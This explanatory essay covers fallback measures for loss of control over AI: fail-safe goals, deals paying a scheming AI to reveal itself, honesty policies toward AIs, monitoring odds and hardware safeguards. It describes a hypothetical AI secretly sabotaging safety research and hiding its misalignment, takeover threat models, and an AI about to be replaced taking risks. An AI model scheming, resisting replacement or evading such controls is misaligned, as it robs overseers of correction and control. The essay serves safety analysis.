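The severity of different failures also matters when choosing precautions in case prevention fails. Researchers have proposed designing AI systems so that a loss of control wouldn't lead to mass suffering, paying misaligned systems to give themselves up, and strengthening infrastructure so that people could regain control.

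### Fail-safe design

In *Suffering focused AI safety*, Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a measure fail-safe if, when control fails, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without the measure. Train brakes work on the same principle. They lock if they lose air pressure, so a broken brake stops the train.

This measure might lead to an empty future instead of one full of suffering, but it wouldn't return power to people and might not save anyone now alive. Sotala and Gloor argue that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale is in the common interest of many value systems. That seems right, since people can mostly agree on avoiding the worst futures even if they disagree about which future is best.

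Gloor suggests comparing methods of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each failed, and working on the one least likely to fail terribly. The argument about near misses is a reason to give an AI goals that don't involve human happiness. If its goal were to run a steelworks, for example, a small error in that goal would probably lead only to bad steel.

He also proposes backup goals and dummy goals. A backup goal is simpler and less ambitious than the main goal, and replaces it if the main goal fails certain safety checks. A dummy goal, meant for early research, would be easy to program and interesting enough to show whether the AI was getting cleverer, but fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

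People with different values would have to agree on the safety checks for a backup goal, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. Gloor expects such measures to be easiest to introduce where researchers already worry about safety. A bigger problem today is that developers train their models and have no reliable way to install a backup goal, whereas Gloor was writing in 2016 about goals that programmers specify. Developers can still avoid training that seems to encourage malice, such as contests that reward an AI for lowering its rivals' scores. This is less precise than installing a backup goal, but they could start now.

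It also isn't obvious which goals are safest. Gloor thinks most of the suffering an uncontrolled AI caused would come from things it built to achieve its goal, such as robot workers that can feel, or simulations of evolution. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to limit these, because they would use resources that could become paperclips. An AI that only wanted to protect one paperclip would have little else to do with its resources, so it could run enormous numbers of simulations to study possible threats. Modest goals might therefore lead to more suffering. But an AI with modest goals would also give up less by sparing people, and Gloor notes it might be easier to compromise with. So the design that is best for people alive now might not be best for the long-run future.

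### Paying a misaligned AI to reveal itself

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine a company in March 2028 whose AI, CoCo-Q, is secretly misaligned. CoCo-Q sabotages safety research when it can, but never attempts a takeover because it would probably fail. In December, with CoCo-Q's misalignment still undetected, the company deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. CoCo-Q probably gains nothing from this, since the successor may have quite different goals.

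The company could have offered to pay money into a foundation that served CoCo-Q's interests if CoCo-Q demonstrated its misalignment, stopped its sabotage and reported the security holes it knew about. The deal would need a foundation because an AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

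An example with invented numbers shows why both sides might agree. Suppose that if CoCo-Q stays silent, it has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future, people have a 60 per cent chance and the successor has a 39 per cent chance. If CoCo-Q helps, people's chance rises to 85 per cent and the successor's falls to 15. People promise CoCo-Q 3 per cent of whatever they end up controlling. It can then expect about 2.6 per cent of the future instead of 1, and people can expect about 82 per cent instead of 60. If CoCo-Q thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that people will keep their promise, they have to offer it nearly 5 per cent to make helping worthwhile.

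Promising an AI a share of resources doesn't work if it already has a 50% chance of taking over. Even if it trusted people completely, it would want at least half of everything, and if it thought they had only a 25% chance of keeping their word, no promise would be large enough. This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI that wanted only a little would settle for far less, and one commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for making offers to such systems is extremely strong because the offers would take a tiny share of future resources.

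Deals like this mostly make a takeover less likely, by revealing a hidden failure while people can still contain it. Stastny and his co-authors think the main obstacle is trust. Developers often test models in invented situations, such as the blackmail experiments set at a fictional firm, so an AI that receives an offer has good reason to suspect another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden adds that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. He proposes that developers adopt a rule against deceiving AI systems about deals.

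Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes what such a rule might look like. A company would reserve a pair of markers for statements it promises are true. Only a few administrators could use the markers, and filters would remove them from everyone else's messages. An official would publish a quarterly report on whether the company had followed the policy. The company would also make no fake offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy, and would save the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the models it deployed so that it could compensate those models later.

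The policy would rule out some useful experiments, because researchers learn how models behave by putting them in strange and false situations. It would also work only if the AI believed the policy was real, which the AI might doubt because the company chooses what it reads in training. Forethought thinks advanced models could plausibly tell a real public discussion of the policy from a forged one.

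*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes several obstacles to making deals with these AIs besides a lack of trust. A company has no authority to promise resources on behalf of future humanity. If AI improves very quickly, there may be hardly any time between systems that developers can control without a deal and systems too powerful to accept one. An early AI might also have values so abhorrent, such as wanting to be a sadistic dictator over other minds, that people would rather risk a takeover by a later AI. And although people can check evidence of misalignment immediately, they can't do the same for a promise not to take over. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, and it suggests that none of these barriers rules out every deal.

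The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, which would be more lasting than single deals. They see people and misaligned AI systems as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack first even though both would do better in peace. If the two sides could trade reliably year after year, each would have something to lose by attacking.

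That protection lasts only while people have something the AI systems want. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this kind of cooperation and finds that a device for making promises binding is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. The paper also considers AI systems that police each other. If a share z of them is misaligned and the monitors come from the same population, the chance of catching a misaligned one is:

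q = q<sub>0</sub>(1 − z)

Here q<sub>0</sub> is the chance of catching an offender when every monitor is honest. If q<sub>0</sub> is 80 per cent, the monitors catch 72 per cent of offenders when 10 per cent of the systems are misaligned, but only 32 per cent when 60 per cent are. In the model, misaligned systems die out below a certain share and take over above it, so one trustworthy AI is not enough to stop them.

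### Making an irreversible loss reversible

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" to mean preparing in advance so that fewer losses of control are irreversible. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round.

Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from a system under human control, and this check could be built into their hardware. Power stations could have a physical switch that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site. Governments could monitor equipment that can make pathogens. An AI system would then have to rely on methods that are more likely to fail or expose it, such as persuading the people who control these safeguards.

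Gruetzemacher also wants society to be able to withstand its own emergency measures, above all through reserves of food, medicine and power. Suppose shutting down the grid would kill 100 million people. Counting only people now alive, a shutdown would be worth it if it had more than a 1 in 80 chance of preventing extinction. If reserves reduced the deaths to 10 million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 800. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, and an AI system considering a takeover would have more reason to expect them to act.

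These measures could turn a permanent takeover into a temporary disaster, which would matter enormously for the long-run future. But locks on existing robots don't help if an AI system gets control of a factory and builds robots without locks. An off switch doesn't help if people depend on AI so heavily that nobody wants to use it, as in gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher doesn't address how to detect an incident, and admits that many measures may do little unless most countries adopt them. He also wants experts to list every condition that recovery depends on, but doesn't know which organisation could manage that.

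Resilience could also make some takeover attempts deadlier. Greenblatt argues that a weaker AI system, being less sure of winning, has more to gain from killing people. The people who hold the codes and switches would be obvious targets. Gruetzemacher himself expects that a system about to be replaced might take significant risks once the easy routes to power were gone. However, an AI system that needed human codes to keep its robots running would have a reason to keep at least some people alive. For the long-run future, the benefit of fewer successful takeovers probably outweighs this danger, but the balance might be closer for people who count only deaths.

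### Is "everyone dies" accurate enough to say?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained in its 2024 communications strategy why its message is blunt. It wants the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and fears that ordinary politics will reduce any such law to a useless compromise. It believes policymakers will do enough only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than people "will kill everyone, including their children". MIRI says that many people at other organisations agree in private but express a milder view in public. On this reasoning, talking about survivors is dangerous because it makes half-measures look acceptable.

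Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He estimates about a three in four chance that it wouldn't. Shulman compares the claim that everyone would die to a climate activist saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill the whole population. Critics have also pointed out that Soares doesn't claim to be highly confident that humanity would be left with nothing.

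MIRI's defenders answer that it is fair to say something will happen if you are nearly certain of it. One said he wouldn't use such confident language if he thought humanity had even a 10 per cent chance of keeping some small future, but he thinks the chance is far lower. He added that if MIRI came to expect survivors, it should change its message, even if the new one was less forceful. At least one critic accepted that anyone who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover above 75 per cent can honestly say that everyone will die, but doubted that MIRI's leaders put it that high.

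So the message can be honest but wrong, depending on whether AI systems would care slightly about people. It would be less likely to be wrong if it said that a takeover could kill everyone and would leave any survivors without power. Both sides could agree to that claim, which is still alarming.

The experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber somewhat supports MIRI's worry about caution, because it suggests people may judge a survivable takeover mildly if nobody mentions the long-run future. But the blunt message can also put people off. One commenter on MIRI's strategy puts the chance of doom below 20 per cent and is reluctant to halt a technology he expects to benefit people alive today. He also complains that MIRI's theory makes no predictions anyone could test beforehand.

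The message may also discourage preparation, since someone who is sure that everyone will die has no reason to stockpile food for survivors. Gruetzemacher says researchers have done very little work on managing a loss of control because they assume it would be unmanageable, citing Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example. MIRI does ask governments and AI companies to build one safeguard in advance, an "off-switch" that would let them quickly halt dangerous AI development if they decided to.
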